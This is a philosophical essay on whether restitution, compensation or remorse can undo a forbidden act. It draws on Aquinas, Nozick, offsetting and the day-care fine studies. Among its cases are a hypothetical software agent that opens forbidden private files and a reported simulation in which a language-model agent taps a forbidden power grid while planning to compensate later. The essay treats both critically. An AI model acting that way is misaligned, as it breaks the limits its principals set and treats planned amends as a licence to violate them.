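# Can compensation, regret or restitution undo a forbidden act when we judge whether an agent is ethical?

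## The question and the distinctions it needs

Amends are what a wrongdoer does to put a wrong right, such as apologising, returning stolen goods, paying for damage or doing penance. Judaism, Christianity, Islam and Hinduism all have practices for making amends, and so do courts of law. People disagree much more about what amends achieve than about whether a wrongdoer should make them. Nearly everyone thinks better of a thief who repays the money than of one who keeps it. It is harder to say whether repayment changes anything about the theft or only makes up the victim's loss, and harder still to say whether a person who has stolen and repaid is ethical. The same question now applies to machines, because anyone who wants to certify a robot or a piece of software as "ethical" has to decide whether it should keep the certificate if it commits a bad act and then repairs the harm.

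In one invented case, the treasurer of a small club takes 1,000 from the club's fund for her own use. Some weeks later she confesses to the members, apologises, and returns the 1,000 with 50 in interest. In another, a software agent (a program that carries out tasks without a person approving each step) has instructions not to open a folder of private files. It opens the files anyway and copies some. It then reports what it did and deletes its copies, and the company that runs it pays the owner of the files.

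The two cases are broadly similar, but the treasurer makes all her amends herself, while the software agent makes some and a company makes the rest. It is also unclear whether anyone in the second case apologised or felt anything.

### The vocabulary

An act is forbidden when morality rules it out for the agent in the circumstances, all things considered. It is permitted when it is not forbidden, and obligatory when not doing it is forbidden. Both cases assume that the original act was forbidden. Returning the 1,000 is obligatory only because the treasurer took it. Paying the 50 may also be obligatory, or it may be permitted but not obligatory, depending on what the club lost while it was without the money.

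An act is forbidden in this sense only if morality rules it out all things considered. Suppose the club's rules bar the treasurer from spending without a vote, but the clubhouse roof starts to collapse and she pays a builder out of the fund that night. She has broken a club rule, but if morality permits what she did, there is no forbidden act to undo.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) puts the idea of a forbidden act into formal terms. It describes a situation by variables that are either true or false, and defines a forbidden state as a variable paired with the value that a moral rule bars it from having. In the paper's toy example, the variables record whether the agent has an apple, has gambled, and has won a trip to Hawaii, and a rule against gambling bars "has gambled" from being true. When the results of each action are certain, nothing can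 outweigh a forbidden state, so even a guaranteed trip to Hawaii would not make up for the gambling.

The treasurer's case needs at least two such variables, "the fund is short" and "the treasurer has taken money from the fund". Her repayment makes the first false again, but the second remains true from then on. Much of the disagreement about amends arises because people have different variables in mind when they call something forbidden.

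Harm is the loss or injury that the victim suffers, and a wrong is the breach of what the victim was owed. They usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. If the club had no bills to pay during those weeks, the treasurer may have done it almost no harm, but she still betrayed its trust. The owner of the private files may never have noticed anything, but still had a claim that the software agent stay out of them. If the club's bank had failed, the fund would have lost the 1,000, but the treasurer would have wronged nobody.

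Restitution means giving back the thing taken or restoring the earlier state of affairs. Compensation means giving something of equal value for a loss that the wrongdoer does not restore in kind. The 1,000 is restitution, even if the banknotes are different, and the 50 is compensation for the weeks in which the club could not use its money. Deleting the copies is partial restitution. It returns the files to their owner's sole possession but cannot restore the weeks of lost privacy, which the operator tries to compensate for with a payment.

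Regret is the wish that something had gone otherwise, and people can regret things that were not their fault, as the club's members regret the whole affair. Remorse is narrower because it requires the painful recognition that one has done wrong oneself, with the wish not to have done it. A treasurer who is sorry only because an auditor is coming feels regret but not remorse, though observers may be unable to tell the two apart for some time.

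In an apology, the wrongdoer admits the act to the victim, accepts that it was wrong and expresses remorse. The software agent's report might be complete and accurate without containing an apology, just as the treasurer could have confessed the theft with complete indifference. When victims forgive, they give up their resentment against the wrongdoer. The members can forgive the treasurer only if they think she did something wrong. Forgiveness is also separate from repayment, since the members can forgive her and still want their 1,000 back, or still resent her after she returns it.

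### Five things that "undo" could mean

When someone says that the treasurer has undone what she did, or that she never can, the claim could be any of the following.

1. The act has not happened. It is no longer the case that she took the money.
2. The act happened but was not wrong, or has stopped being wrong.
3. She has discharged her debt to the club, and the members have no further claim on her.
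4. She no longer deserves blame for it.
5. The verdict on her as an agent has changed, so that a judge who would have called her unethical in the weeks after the theft should now call her ethical.

The debt, the blame for the act and the verdict on the agent can easily change independently. If the treasurer's brother repays the club behind her back, the financial part of the debt is gone, but she has done nothing that could affect her blame. If she is deeply remorseful but bankrupt, her blame may have lessened (on some views), but the club is still 1,000 short. The software agent's operator has paid the owner, but it would be odd to conclude from the payment alone that the software agent is now more ethical. The club's members may also think that the treasurer still deserves blame for one theft, committed years ago under pressure, and that she is on the whole an honest woman.

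Arguments on this subject often go wrong by proving a point about one of the five and then drawing a conclusion about another. For example, "What's done is done" is true in the sense that the act happened. But people use it to argue that repayment is pointless, which is a claim about debts, or that the thief will always be a thief, which is a claim about the verdict.

### The past is fixed

Amends cannot change the fact that an act happened. Aristotle makes this point in *Nicomachean Ethics* while explaining choice. Choice involves deliberation, he argues, and people deliberate only about future things that could still turn out one way or another, so no one chooses to have sacked Troy. He then quotes with approval the tragic poet Agathon, who wrote that the one power even God lacks is the power to undo what has been done.

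In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas gave a proof that even God cannot change the past, in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether God can make the past not to have been?* (available online from the Christian Classics Ethereal Library, CCEL). On his account, God's omnipotence does not extend to contradictions. It is a contradiction that Socrates is sitting and is not sitting, and equally that he sat and did not sit. Changing the past would require the second contradiction. Aquinas adds Augustine's remark that to ask for this is to ask that something true be false by the very fact that it is true. The argument does not depend on the theology, so it also shows that a treasurer with 1,050 cannot change the past.

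Aquinas considers the objection that God could have prevented Socrates from running before he ran, and God's power has not diminished since, so God should still be able to bring it about that Socrates did not run. The reply is that God's power is the same, but preventing the run was possible only before it happened. Similarly, the treasurer could have left the money alone in the minute before she took it. She no longer has that option, and no amount of effort or money can restore it.

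A further objection bears on amends. God can restore charity, the love of God that a sinner loses by sinning. Charity is greater than virginity, so God should also be able to restore lost virginity, and thereby make what was corrupt not to have been corrupt. Aquinas replies that God can remove every corruption of mind and body, but cannot remove the fact that the woman was corrupted, or from any sinner "the fact of having sinned". The example is dated, but the treasurer's case needs its distinction between the condition an act leaves behind, which someone may be able to repair, and the fact that the agent did the act, which no one can change.

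A debt belongs with the conditions. Suppose the treasurer took 1,000 from the club in March and repaid it in May. "She took 1,000 in March" is still true after she repays it, but "She owes the club 1,000" is true in April and false in June. Repayment ends the debt without changing what happened in March. The debt even depends on the theft remaining a fact. If the theft could be erased from history, she would owe nothing, and the 1,000 she handed over would be a gift. Aristotle's remark about deliberation also applies here. The treasurer cannot choose not to have taken the money, but she can deliberate about whether to give it back.

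Whether blame and the verdict should ever change is an open question for a similar reason. Both are judgements that someone makes at a particular time about an agent as she is then, in light of what she did earlier. Perhaps neither should ever change, and a person who has once betrayed a trust deserves blame for it until she dies. But the fact that the past is fixed does not establish this. It would need an argument about what blame is for, or about what "ethical" means. The treasurer might be honest again even though it can never again be true that she has never stolen.

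The wrongness of the act is the least clear of the four. The argument from the fixed past does not by itself settle whether the act was wrong, because some truths about an earlier event depend on later ones. Whether a shot fired on Monday was the first shot of a war depends on whether there is a war by Friday, though the war changes nothing that happened on Monday. If the wrongness of taking the money consisted partly in not making it good afterwards, then repayment could bear on whether the taking was wrong without changing what happened in March. Some philosophers do hold that compensation can right a wrong. They may be mistaken, but the fact that the past is fixed is not enough to show it.

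### Why the answer matters for classifying agents

Suppose we count an agent as ethical only if it never commits a forbidden act. A single forbidden act violates this condition, and no later act can change that. The treasurer can therefore be classified as unethical on the day of the theft, whether she goes on to confess and repay or leaves the country with the money. Her remorse, her apology and the 50 in interest may matter a great deal to the club, but they don't affect the classification.

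Formal work on robots uses a condition of this kind. In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour of Robots*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) treat "ethical", like "legal", as a property of a robot's actions, and ask whether an observer can find out if a given robot's actions *always* have it. One of their proofs uses a robot that follows the rules while it runs a long calculation in the background. If the calculation ever finishes, the robot switches to a different set of actions, some of which break the rules. The robot meets the condition only if it never switches, and no number of good actions before or after the switch would change that.

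van Leeuwen and Wiedermann have no term for repair. The check they imagine for a single interaction works from the robots' programs, current states and situations, with no record of what went before, so the software agent's deletion of its copies would show up as one more action, acceptable in itself and unconnected to the files it had opened. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to ask whether a program meets its specification. It does not show that "always" is the right standard for calling an agent ethical. They adopt it, and it is only one of at least four rules a judge could use: an agent might need a clean record, or adequate amends for each forbidden act, or enough good to balance the harm, or simply a good character now.

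One difficulty with letting amends count is that an agent can plan them in advance. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) reports a simulation in which agents running on language models needed power to survive and could get it from a city grid they were forbidden to use. When the shared battery was empty, one agent running on Qwen 2.5 72B, an older model, decided to tap the grid. In its written reasoning, it predicted that it would feel guilt and an impulse to put the mistake right, then wrote, "I will plan to use this power to help others in the future." The paper calls this premeditated compensation and reports that it never arose in a condition where guilt came only after the violation, as an immediate and unavoidable consequence.

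A couple of passages of one model's reasoning are weak evidence of how often software will behave like this, and no evidence that anything felt guilty, but they show the pattern clearly. The agent planned to help "others", who need not be the people with a claim on the grid, so even if it had kept to its plan, it might have repaid nobody it had wronged. A treasurer who thinks the same way has already decided when she will repay the 1,000 before she takes it. She may hand over the same 1,050 on the same day as the treasurer who repays because she is ashamed, and a judge who looks only at the club's accounts cannot tell them apart.

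## First step: was the act forbidden, or permitted on condition of payment?

A judge has to establish that an act was forbidden before asking what amends can do for the agent. Suppose a hotel guest drinks a bottle of water from the minibar and pays for it when she leaves. Like the treasurer, she took something that belonged to someone else and later handed over its value. But the hotel offers the water to any guest who will pay, so she made a permitted purchase and has nothing to undo. The same goes for a driver who keeps a rental car for an extra day at the posted rate.

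### Crossing a boundary and paying for it

Robert Nozick proposed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that some acts against people's rights are permitted on condition of compensation. He pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her and asks whether others always need her consent to cross it, or may cross without it if they compensate her fully, leaving her no worse off than if they had stayed out. A fully compensated person has no obvious complaint, and some crossings do a lot of good.

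Nozick permits only some crossings on condition of compensation. One of his reasons is that people who knew a stranger might break their arm and then compensate them in full would still be afraid, and anyone whose arm stayed intact would receive nothing for the fear. Another is that compensating someone afterwards can be cheaper than buying their consent. Suppose the organiser of a festival would gain 1,000 by using a farmer's field, and the farmer would lose 200. If the organiser has to ask, they will agree on a price between 200 and 1,000. If he may take the field and compensate afterwards, he pays only 200 and keeps the other 800. Roughly, then, the permission covers crossings that do not cause general fear and where getting consent beforehand is impossible or far too costly. A plausible example is scraping a stranger's parked car while pushing it out of the way of a flood.

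Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, reconstructs an argument that could support permitting harm on condition of payment. If the victim is indifferent between being left alone and being harmed and compensated, she does not mind the second, and if she does not mind it, it is permissible. People reason this way when they borrow a partner's umbrella in the rain. But a person gives consent before the act. Hayenhjelm points out that the victim's indifference is a comparison between two situations that cannot both occur, so whoever harms her has to guess at it in advance. The person who harms her also ends up deciding when the payment is enough.

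Peter Railton replied to Nozick in 1985 that compensation, used like this, is "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends." The victim loses her entitlement to decide certain matters for herself, and even a generous payment does not restore it. Hayenhjelm describes a bully who routinely violates another person's rights and fully compensates him each time. The payments suggest that the bully is willing to pay to violate those rights, which is very different from respecting them.

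The bully is a good objection to a general permission to cross boundaries and pay compensation, but Nozick also rejects that permission. His narrower one is harder to dismiss, because the car's absent owner could not have decided anything before the water arrived. Railton's point is strongest where the agent could have asked first, as with the treasurer, who took the money without asking the members for a loan, though she could have done so at any meeting.

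### Property rules and liability rules

Legal theorists have a vocabulary for this difference. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced it in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants what a person is entitled to must buy it from her at a price she accepts, and she can refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without her agreement if he pays a value that a court or another public body sets. A homeowner typically has the protection of a property rule against a neighbour who would like her garden, but only that of a liability rule against a government that needs the garden for a road. (Calabresi and Melamed's third category, inalienability, covers things that the holder may not sell even if she wants to, such as her own freedom.)

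The usual argument for a liability rule is that bargaining would fail. A road may need land from hundreds of owners, any of whom could hold out for most of the profit, and no driver can negotiate in advance with everyone she might run into. Calabresi and Melamed also use the distinction to explain why the law punishes thieves instead of just charging them for what they take. If thieves only had to pay the value of the goods, every property rule would become a liability rule, and owners would lose the power to refuse. Likewise, if the club could ask the treasurer only for repayment with 50 in interest, every future treasurer could borrow from the fund at will, on terms the members had never agreed to.

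A legal liability rule does not establish that the act is morally permitted. Legislators may settle for damages because punishment is expensive or nobody can prove intent. If a factory owner knowingly poisons his neighbours' wells and then pays court-ordered damages, he has met his legal obligation but may still have done something morally forbidden.

### Debts that follow from justified acts

In the cases so far, payment was either a condition of the permission or an attempt to make up for a forbidden act, but sometimes it is neither. The best-known example is from Joel Feinberg's essay on euthanasia and the right to life (1978). A backpacker, caught in a blizzard that threatens her life, finds a locked cabin that is plainly someone's private property. She breaks a window, shelters inside for three days, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks she is justified,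 and few people disagree, but most people think she owes the owner something afterwards.

The Supreme Court of Minnesota reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm began. Leaving was too dangerous, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the lines as they wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock and caused $500 in damage. The majority accepted that the ship's master had acted prudently, but held that the shipowner must pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. The majority added that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the lines had parted without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. The dissenters called the damage an unavoidable accident and said that people who build docks and do business with ships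 take that risk. The judges disagreed about who should bear the loss, but none of them thought the master should have cast off into the storm.

One explanation of these cases uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right, from *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977). If someone has a right that something not happen, a person who makes it happen infringes that right, but she violates it only if she acts wrongly in doing so. The backpacker infringes the owner's right to his cabin without violating it, and the infringement explains why she owes him for the window. The treasurer violated a right by taking the money.

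A rival explanation is that the owner never had a right against people in mortal danger, because the right contains an exception for emergencies. This explains why the backpacker may go in, but it explains less clearly why she should then pay, since she used nothing that the owner was entitled to refuse her. Defenders of the exception can answer that she would otherwise keep a benefit at the owner's expense, and the majority's reasoning in *Vincent* fits that answer fairly well. We can judge the backpacker without settling the dispute, since on either account she did nothing forbidden and owes the money.

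According to Hayenhjelm, Gerald Gaus holds that compensation can restore the moral balance *only* if the infringement was justified. If he is right, the backpacker could settle everything between her and the owner by paying compensation, but a payment from the treasurer would not settle everything.

### Dirty hands

Public officials sometimes face choices in which every option sacrifices something much more serious than the property the backpacker damaged. Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. Nick (2025), in *Do Dirty-Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations?*, discusses a case from Northern Ireland. On 31 July 1972, three car bombs in the village of Claudy killed nine people. The Police Ombudsman concluded in a 2010 report that the Secretary of State, a Catholic cardinal and the chief constable had conspired to cover up the suspected involvement of a priest, James Chesney. Police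 never questioned him, and he moved quietly to the Republic of Ireland. The Ombudsman acknowledged that arresting a priest in one of the worst years of the conflict might have increased the violence.

Nick assumes for the sake of argument that this was the officials' motive and that they chose the better of two bad options. Even so, they set aside the victims' claim to justice. She draws on Michael Stocker's view that an agent in this position should count the losing consideration twice, once when deciding what to do and again on its own afterwards, because it still matters after it loses. Nick concludes that the officials, or the institutions they represented, owe the victims reparation. The government apologised in 2010 but refused a further investigation. The families obtained compensation from police and government only after a long legal battle, in a confidential settlement with no admission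 of liability.

One objection is that someone with a good enough reason owes no compensation. Phillip Montague describes someone who arrives late to meet a friend because he stopped to help at the scene of an accident. Montague thinks he owes the friend nothing more than an explanation. Nick replies that the example depends on how little the friend lost, and that an explanation would be a poor response to people whose relatives died in a bombing. That seems right, since the backpacker in the cabin has an excellent explanation and still owes for the furniture. Another objection is about who should pay. If one person breaks into a house to take medical supplies for another who would otherwise die, the patient should plausibly reimburse the householder. Nick accepts this, but thinks officials are a special case because they took on their roles knowing such choices would come up.

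The vocabulary in this literature can mislead. Writers on dirty hands often say that the official "did wrong" by doing what she ought to do. Neil Levy goes as far as to say that the best available act can be categorically wrong, though the person who does it is not to blame. In the terms set out earlier, the official wronged the victims, because she breached something she owed them. If covering up the priest's role really was what morality required of her, all things considered, it was not a forbidden act. (Philosophers who believe in true moral dilemmas would add that sometimes every option is forbidden. That is a stronger claim, and the duty to make reparation does not depend on it.)

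A judge cannot infer that an agent did something forbidden from the fact that it owes amends, even though most people who owe amends have behaved badly. An agent that causes damage in a justified emergency may have to pay for it, but it has done nothing forbidden.

### Moral offsetting

In moral offsetting, unlike the cases so far, the payment usually goes to someone other than the person who bore the loss. Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting* (2019), describes Jeff, who used to avoid meat because of the harm to animals. He calculates that donating $200 to animal charities would prevent as much harm as a year of eating meat would cause, so he goes back to eating meat and gives an extra $200 each year. Foerster assumes that eating meat is otherwise wrong, and asks whether the donation could make it permissible. Scott Alexander discussed the same sort of arrangement in a blog post, "Ethics Offsets"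 (2015).

It is surprisingly hard to explain why many people think it is reasonable to offset a flight, but almost nobody thinks it is reasonable to offset an assault, even if the attacker gives enough to charity to prevent ten other assaults.

Offsetting a flight may not be moral offsetting. By Foerster's definition, the bad act must still be harmful when the agent also does the good one. Dropping a child at football practice would be wrong if the parent never came back, but nobody would call the pick-up an offset, because a child whose parent returns has not been harmed. John Broome's argument in *Climate Matters* (2012) places carbon offsets in roughly this category. Emissions do harm by adding to the total greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. If a passenger causes a tonne of emissions and prevents or removes another tonne, she adds nothing to the total, so on Broome's view she harms nobody.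 By contrast, the victim of an assault is still injured whatever the attacker does for other people. Vacchablogga's blog post *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019) also distinguishes the two practices in its title.

Broome's conclusion is open to dispute. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, rejects both premises behind arguments of this type: that emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting, and that only the net result of emissions matters morally. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, defends offsets but concedes that they probably shift climate harms onto different people. He thinks this need not be unjust. But if offsets do shift harms, the flight is a little more like the assault than Broome suggests, because somebody may be worse off than if the passenger had stayed at home.

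Versions of consequentialism also disagree about Jeff. On one version, an act is permissible if its outcome would be at least as good as what would happen if the agent didn't do it. Jeff wouldn't make the extra donation if he gave up meat, so eating meat is permissible for him. Another version requires an act to belong to the best set of acts the agent could perform. Jeff could give up meat and donate anyway, so eating meat is wrong. The first version can permit a harmful act because the agent is unwilling to do good without it, and Foerster notes that some philosophers reject it for results like this.

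Kantian ethics draws the line differently, between imperfect and perfect duties. An agent has to act on an imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others, only some of the time, so helping one person can make it permissible not to help another. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to injure people intentionally, applies every time, so good done elsewhere doesn't make a violation permissible. Alexander later proposed a similar division, in which an agent can offset acts whose only fault is that they make the world worse, but not acts that break the rules people rely on to live together.

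These principles all rule out offsetting an assault. A judge can get much the same answers without choosing a moral theory by asking whether anyone still has a complaint of his own after the agent has done both the act and the good deed. If an offset works as Broome describes, there may be nobody with such a complaint, but the victim of an assault always has one. If animals have claims against people who eat them, the animals Jeff eats also still have a complaint, since his donation helps other animals.

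Foerster also considers whether a good act can offset the blameworthiness of a bad one that remains wrong, so that the agent is no worse a person morally than if he had done neither. On one leading account, people deserve praise for an act to the extent that they do it for the reasons that make it good. If Jeff donates only to keep his own moral score level, then he deserves no praise that could offset his blame for the meat. Foerster thinks Jeff can still offset it, but only if he is also moved to some extent by concern for those he helps. The weaker that concern is, the better the deed has to be. If Jeff has only a little, Foerster finds it unclear whether donating 200 dollars would be enough, but even a small fraction of the credit for giving a kidney to a stranger would presumably outweigh the blame for the meat.

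This may be true, but it concerns the agent's overall standing, which the balance rule measures. It does not show that Jeff deserves no blame for eating meat, let alone that he was permitted to eat it.

### When day-care centres charged parents for lateness

Whether a payment is a price or a penalty depends partly on how the people involved see it, and charging them can change their view. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence, from a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (a little under three dollars) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late.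 The other four served as controls. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the published counts:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

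Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. In "A Fine Is a Price", Gneezy and Rustichini give two explanations that fit the data equally well, and they do not choose between them. The first is that parents had seen the waiting teacher as doing them a favour, which they should not abuse. Once there was a charge, they saw her time as a service they could buy, and they kept that view after the charge ended. The second is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and might have feared that the centre would expel their child. The small fine suggested to them that nothing worse was coming. On this account, they learned something about the likely punishment, and their view of whether lateness was acceptable need not have changed.

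Critics have also questioned the data. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, whom Econlib quoted in 2005, objected that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. Nick Brown, quoted in *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), found it suspicious that the number of children in each centre never appeared to change. A reader replied that the paper gives only one figure per centre, which could be the number enrolled.

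*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a follow-up in ten centres, run partly in response to Rubinstein, who was given the chance to telephone the managers. Lateness again rose with the fine, and it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. This evidence is helpful, but the write-up is a draft of a few pages by the same two researchers as the original study, and it is inconsistent about the week in which the fine began. A survey that asked online respondents to imagine being the parents found instead that the fine reduced lateness, though people may be poor at predicting how they would behave in that situation.

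In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), participants accepted payment for a task, and anyone who then failed to do it left a partner with extra work. Making defaulters pay the partner did not change how much work people did on average, but participants who generally cared about others did less, while the more selfish ones did more. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, so that it could not look like a deal with the partner, the participants who cared about others complied more. This is the most direct support for the idea that some people treat compensation as permission. It also suggests that the effect depends on who receives the payment and does not occur in everyone.

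None of this shows that the parents were morally permitted to be late. The notice on the bulletin board called the charge a fine and gave parents' lateness as the reason for it, which is how people describe a charge meant to stop something. At most, the experiments show that an agent who pays may sincerely but wrongly believe that it has bought permission.

### A test for the first step

A judge can sort most of these cases by asking whether the act would have been acceptable if the agent had planned from the start to do it and pay. The hotel guest passes this test, since she can decide at breakfast to drink the water that evening and the hotel would gladly sell it to her. The treasurer fails because the decision to lend the money belonged to the members. They would still have had good reason to object if she had set aside 1,050 before she touched the fund.

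The judge has to keep the circumstances of the act fixed when imagining the plan. The backpacker passes if she breaks the window in the blizzard intending to pay, but she fails if she leaves her tent at home because she knows there is a cabin on the route and can afford a new window. In that case she has made the emergency part of her plan, and the owner could fairly complain that she should have asked him.

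When an agent passes, the judge should then ask whether the act would have been acceptable *without* the intention to pay. The hotel guest's act would not have been, because taking the water with no intention of paying is theft, so payment was a condition of her permission. A backpacker with no money and no prospect of any may still go into the cabin to save her life, so her permission never depended on payment. If she later comes into money and refuses to pay, she does wrong then, but her refusal does not turn the break-in into a burglary.

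The test is less decisive when people disagree about whether the payment is a fee or a fine. A parent who decides at noon to collect her child an hour late and pay the 10 shekels passes if the centre is charging for an extra hour of care, but fails if it is trying to get its teachers home on time. The judge would have to find out which it is, most easily by asking the manager whether she would mind if every parent did the same.

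## What giving back or paying can repair

The treasurer had no permission to take the money on condition that she pay it back later, so a judge can treat the theft as a forbidden act and ask what her payment of 1,050 repaired. It clearly repaired the club's accounts. Philosophers disagree about whether a payment can also repair the wrong she did to the members.

Hayenhjelm calls the two main positions the strong and the weak compensation claim. According to the strong claim, full compensation is enough to right a wrong, so that morally the victim is where she would have been if nothing had happened. According to the weak claim, full compensation repairs the harm but not all of the wrong. Robert Goodin comes closest to stating the strong claim. In *Theories of Compensation* (1989), he writes that compensation serves to "right what would otherwise count as wrongful injuries", although he doesn't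 think it can do so in every case. Joel Feinberg says that compensation can "restore the moral equilibrium", as an apology would. In a chapter of Chapman's collection *Compensatory Justice* (1991), Gaus defends the weak claim and concludes that "transfer of resources cannot right a wrong." Rodney Roberts allows that a payment can help to right a wrong, but only if an apology comes with it.

### Making the victim no worse off

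To test the strong claim, we need to know when compensation is full. Nozick defines it as full when the victim is no worse off than she would have been without the act. In economists' terms, the payment returns her to the same indifference curve, meaning that she ranks the two situations equally. Suppose the club paid its rent late because of the missing 1,000 and was charged a fee of 30, and that the money would have earned 5 in the bank. Full compensation is then 1,035, and the treasurer has paid 15 too much. If compensation must also cover the members' distress at the theft, as Gaus thinks it should, the right figure is higher and nobody could calculate it precisely.

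Hayenhjelm points out that the definition can be read in two ways. On what she calls the "no worse off" reading, compensation is full if the victim's wellbeing is back at its old level, and only wellbeing counts. On the other reading, the victim's own preferences count, and compensation is full if the victim would not mind being harmed and paid.

The "no worse off" reading fails when a wrong does no harm. Arthur Ripstein argues in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) that such wrongs are familiar, and that a state which prohibited only harmful conduct would miss them. In his best-known example, an intruder enters your house while you are out, without damaging the lock, naps in your bed, and leaves everything as he found it. You are no worse off, so he owes you no compensation. On this reading, the strong claim would therefore imply that no wrong remains once he leaves.

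Wrongs that benefit the victim are an even harder case. If the treasurer had bet the 1,000 on a horse, won, and returned 1,300, the club would be better off than under an honest treasurer, but the members would still have every reason to be angry with her. Hayenhjelm worries most about victims who start with very little. Someone who exploits a destitute man but gives him food, shelter and schooling may leave him better off overall than if they had never met. If wellbeing is counted as a single total, the schooling cancels the exploitation. In her simpler example, Olsson steals Anderson's bicycle and then replaces it. A new bicycle would have made up for the loss just as well if a flood had destroyed the old one, so the replacement repairs the loss but not the wrong of stealing.

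Asking whether the victim would mind is a better test, since most people would mind the nap. But the bully who pays every time can pass this test too. After enough of these episodes, the victim might mind however much he was paid, and the bully would have to stop. Hayenhjelm thinks the payments could just as easily shrink as the damage grows, because a victim who has come to think that he doesn't matter much may settle for less each time. She cites Linda Radzik's observation that being wronged can make people doubt their own value.

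A defender of the strong claim can insist that if the victim really is indifferent, nothing remains to repair. According to Gaus, she would have to accept what he calls the purely instrumental theory, on which people accept one another's rights because doing so serves everyone's interests, and rights have no other point. If a thief pays an owner enough that the owner's interests do not suffer, the owner has lost nothing that the right was for, and it would be peevish of him to keep complaining. But then a sufficiently rich person could announce that she will take whatever she likes from anyone, at a generous price. Gaus finds it clear that she would still not have settled matters with the people she took things from, even setting aside any public interest in discouraging her. Anyone who agrees with him needs some account of what rights protect besides our interests. The power to decide for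 oneself, which Railton pointed to, is the obvious candidate.

Returning the thing itself is often better than paying for it. Loren Lomasky argues that this is because people value their particular projects, not the amount of wellbeing they get from them, so an equivalent is always second best. G. A. Cohen thought that people may also reasonably prefer a valuable thing they already have to an equally valuable replacement. Gaus replies that people trade their projects off against one another all the time. An athlete might well agree to laboratory tests that would impair his ability for a month in return for 100,000 dollars. Gaus seems right about most losses, though money is a poor substitute for old letters or a family dog. But even perfect restitution only repairs the harm more completely, so if Olsson returned Anderson's own bicycle undamaged an hour later, he would still have stolen it.

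### Payment as a message

Hayenhjelm accepts that money as such cannot right a wrong, but she defends a version of the strong claim all the same. Her argument is roughly this:

1. Actions have meanings that other people can understand.
2. What makes an action a wrong, over and above any harm, is that it expresses a false view of the victim's worth or rights.
3. To right the wrong, someone has to cancel what it expressed.
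4. Another action can do this by expressing the opposite, and compensation can be such an action.
5. So compensation that fully cancels the original message is enough to right the wrong, even if some of the harm is beyond repair.

The idea in step 2 comes from Jean Hampton, who held that a wrongdoer treats the victim as worth less than she is and so places himself above her. Hegel similarly thought that because a criminal is a rational being, his act lays down a rule that people may act this way. Both were writing about punishment, which they saw as a way of denying what the criminal had expressed. Radzik compares a wrong to testimony, which the victim, onlookers or the wrongdoer himself may come to believe. Until somebody corrects it, the insult and the threat remain. In the treasurer's case, the testimony would be that the members' decisions about their money don't count when she needs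 the money.

Hayenhjelm thinks compensation has an advantage over punishment here. A court imposes punishment, but the treasurer can offer compensation herself and so show that she now supports the rights she violated.

Not every payment expresses remorse. Hayenhjelm gives the example of the Bullingdon Club, an Oxford dining club (she places it in Cambridge) that had a reputation for wrecking restaurants after its dinners and then paying generously for the damage. If it did this for years, the payments can hardly have expressed remorse, even if polite words came with them. She contrasts the club with a child who accidentally breaks an antique gramophone she knew she should not play with, and offers the owner her entire seashell collection. The shells come nowhere near covering the damage, but the owner can see that she is sorry and wishes she had left the gramophone alone. Hayenhjelm calls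 this kind of offer "apologetic compensation".

The two cases differ in too many ways to be a clean test. The club's members were rich adults who smashed things on purpose, while the child broke one thing by accident, and most owners would probably forgive her without the shells. A better test would compare two members of the club after the same dinner. One sends a cheque for his share of the damage. The other sends the same amount, but also resigns from the club and spends his weekends repairing the dining room. Most people would think the second man had done more to put the wrong right, so the lesson of the seashells seems to hold for adults too.

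Hayenhjelm considers several things that could make a payment apologetic. Perhaps it has to be so large that the wrongdoer could never afford to do the same thing again. This fits the seashells, but it would be strange to demand this of a government, which has to use the same taxes to prevent the next wrong. Effort matters too, and a wrongdoer whose insurer pays has made none. Conspicuous suffering draws attention away from the victim. The most promising suggestion is that the wrongdoer should show that he understands what the victim lost. Suppose he breaks a cup that was its owner's only memento of her grandfather. He might search for a rare cup that she would like, and also try to find her something else to remember her grandfather by. These gifts probably won't replace what she lost, but they will show that he understands the loss.

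She considers a payment successful if a person who knew about both it and the wrong would recognise a genuine act of repair, apologetic enough to be worthy of forgiveness. She doesn't require the victim to forgive, because some people never forgive even trivial wrongs and others forgive terrible ones without being offered anything.

One objection is that any repair comes from the apology rather than the payment. Hayenhjelm largely concedes this, but she replies that words alone could not repair the wrong, because they are easy to say, and sending a cheque with them doesn't make them sincere. The apology has to take the form of an act that changes something for the victim, and she thinks such an act is compensation.

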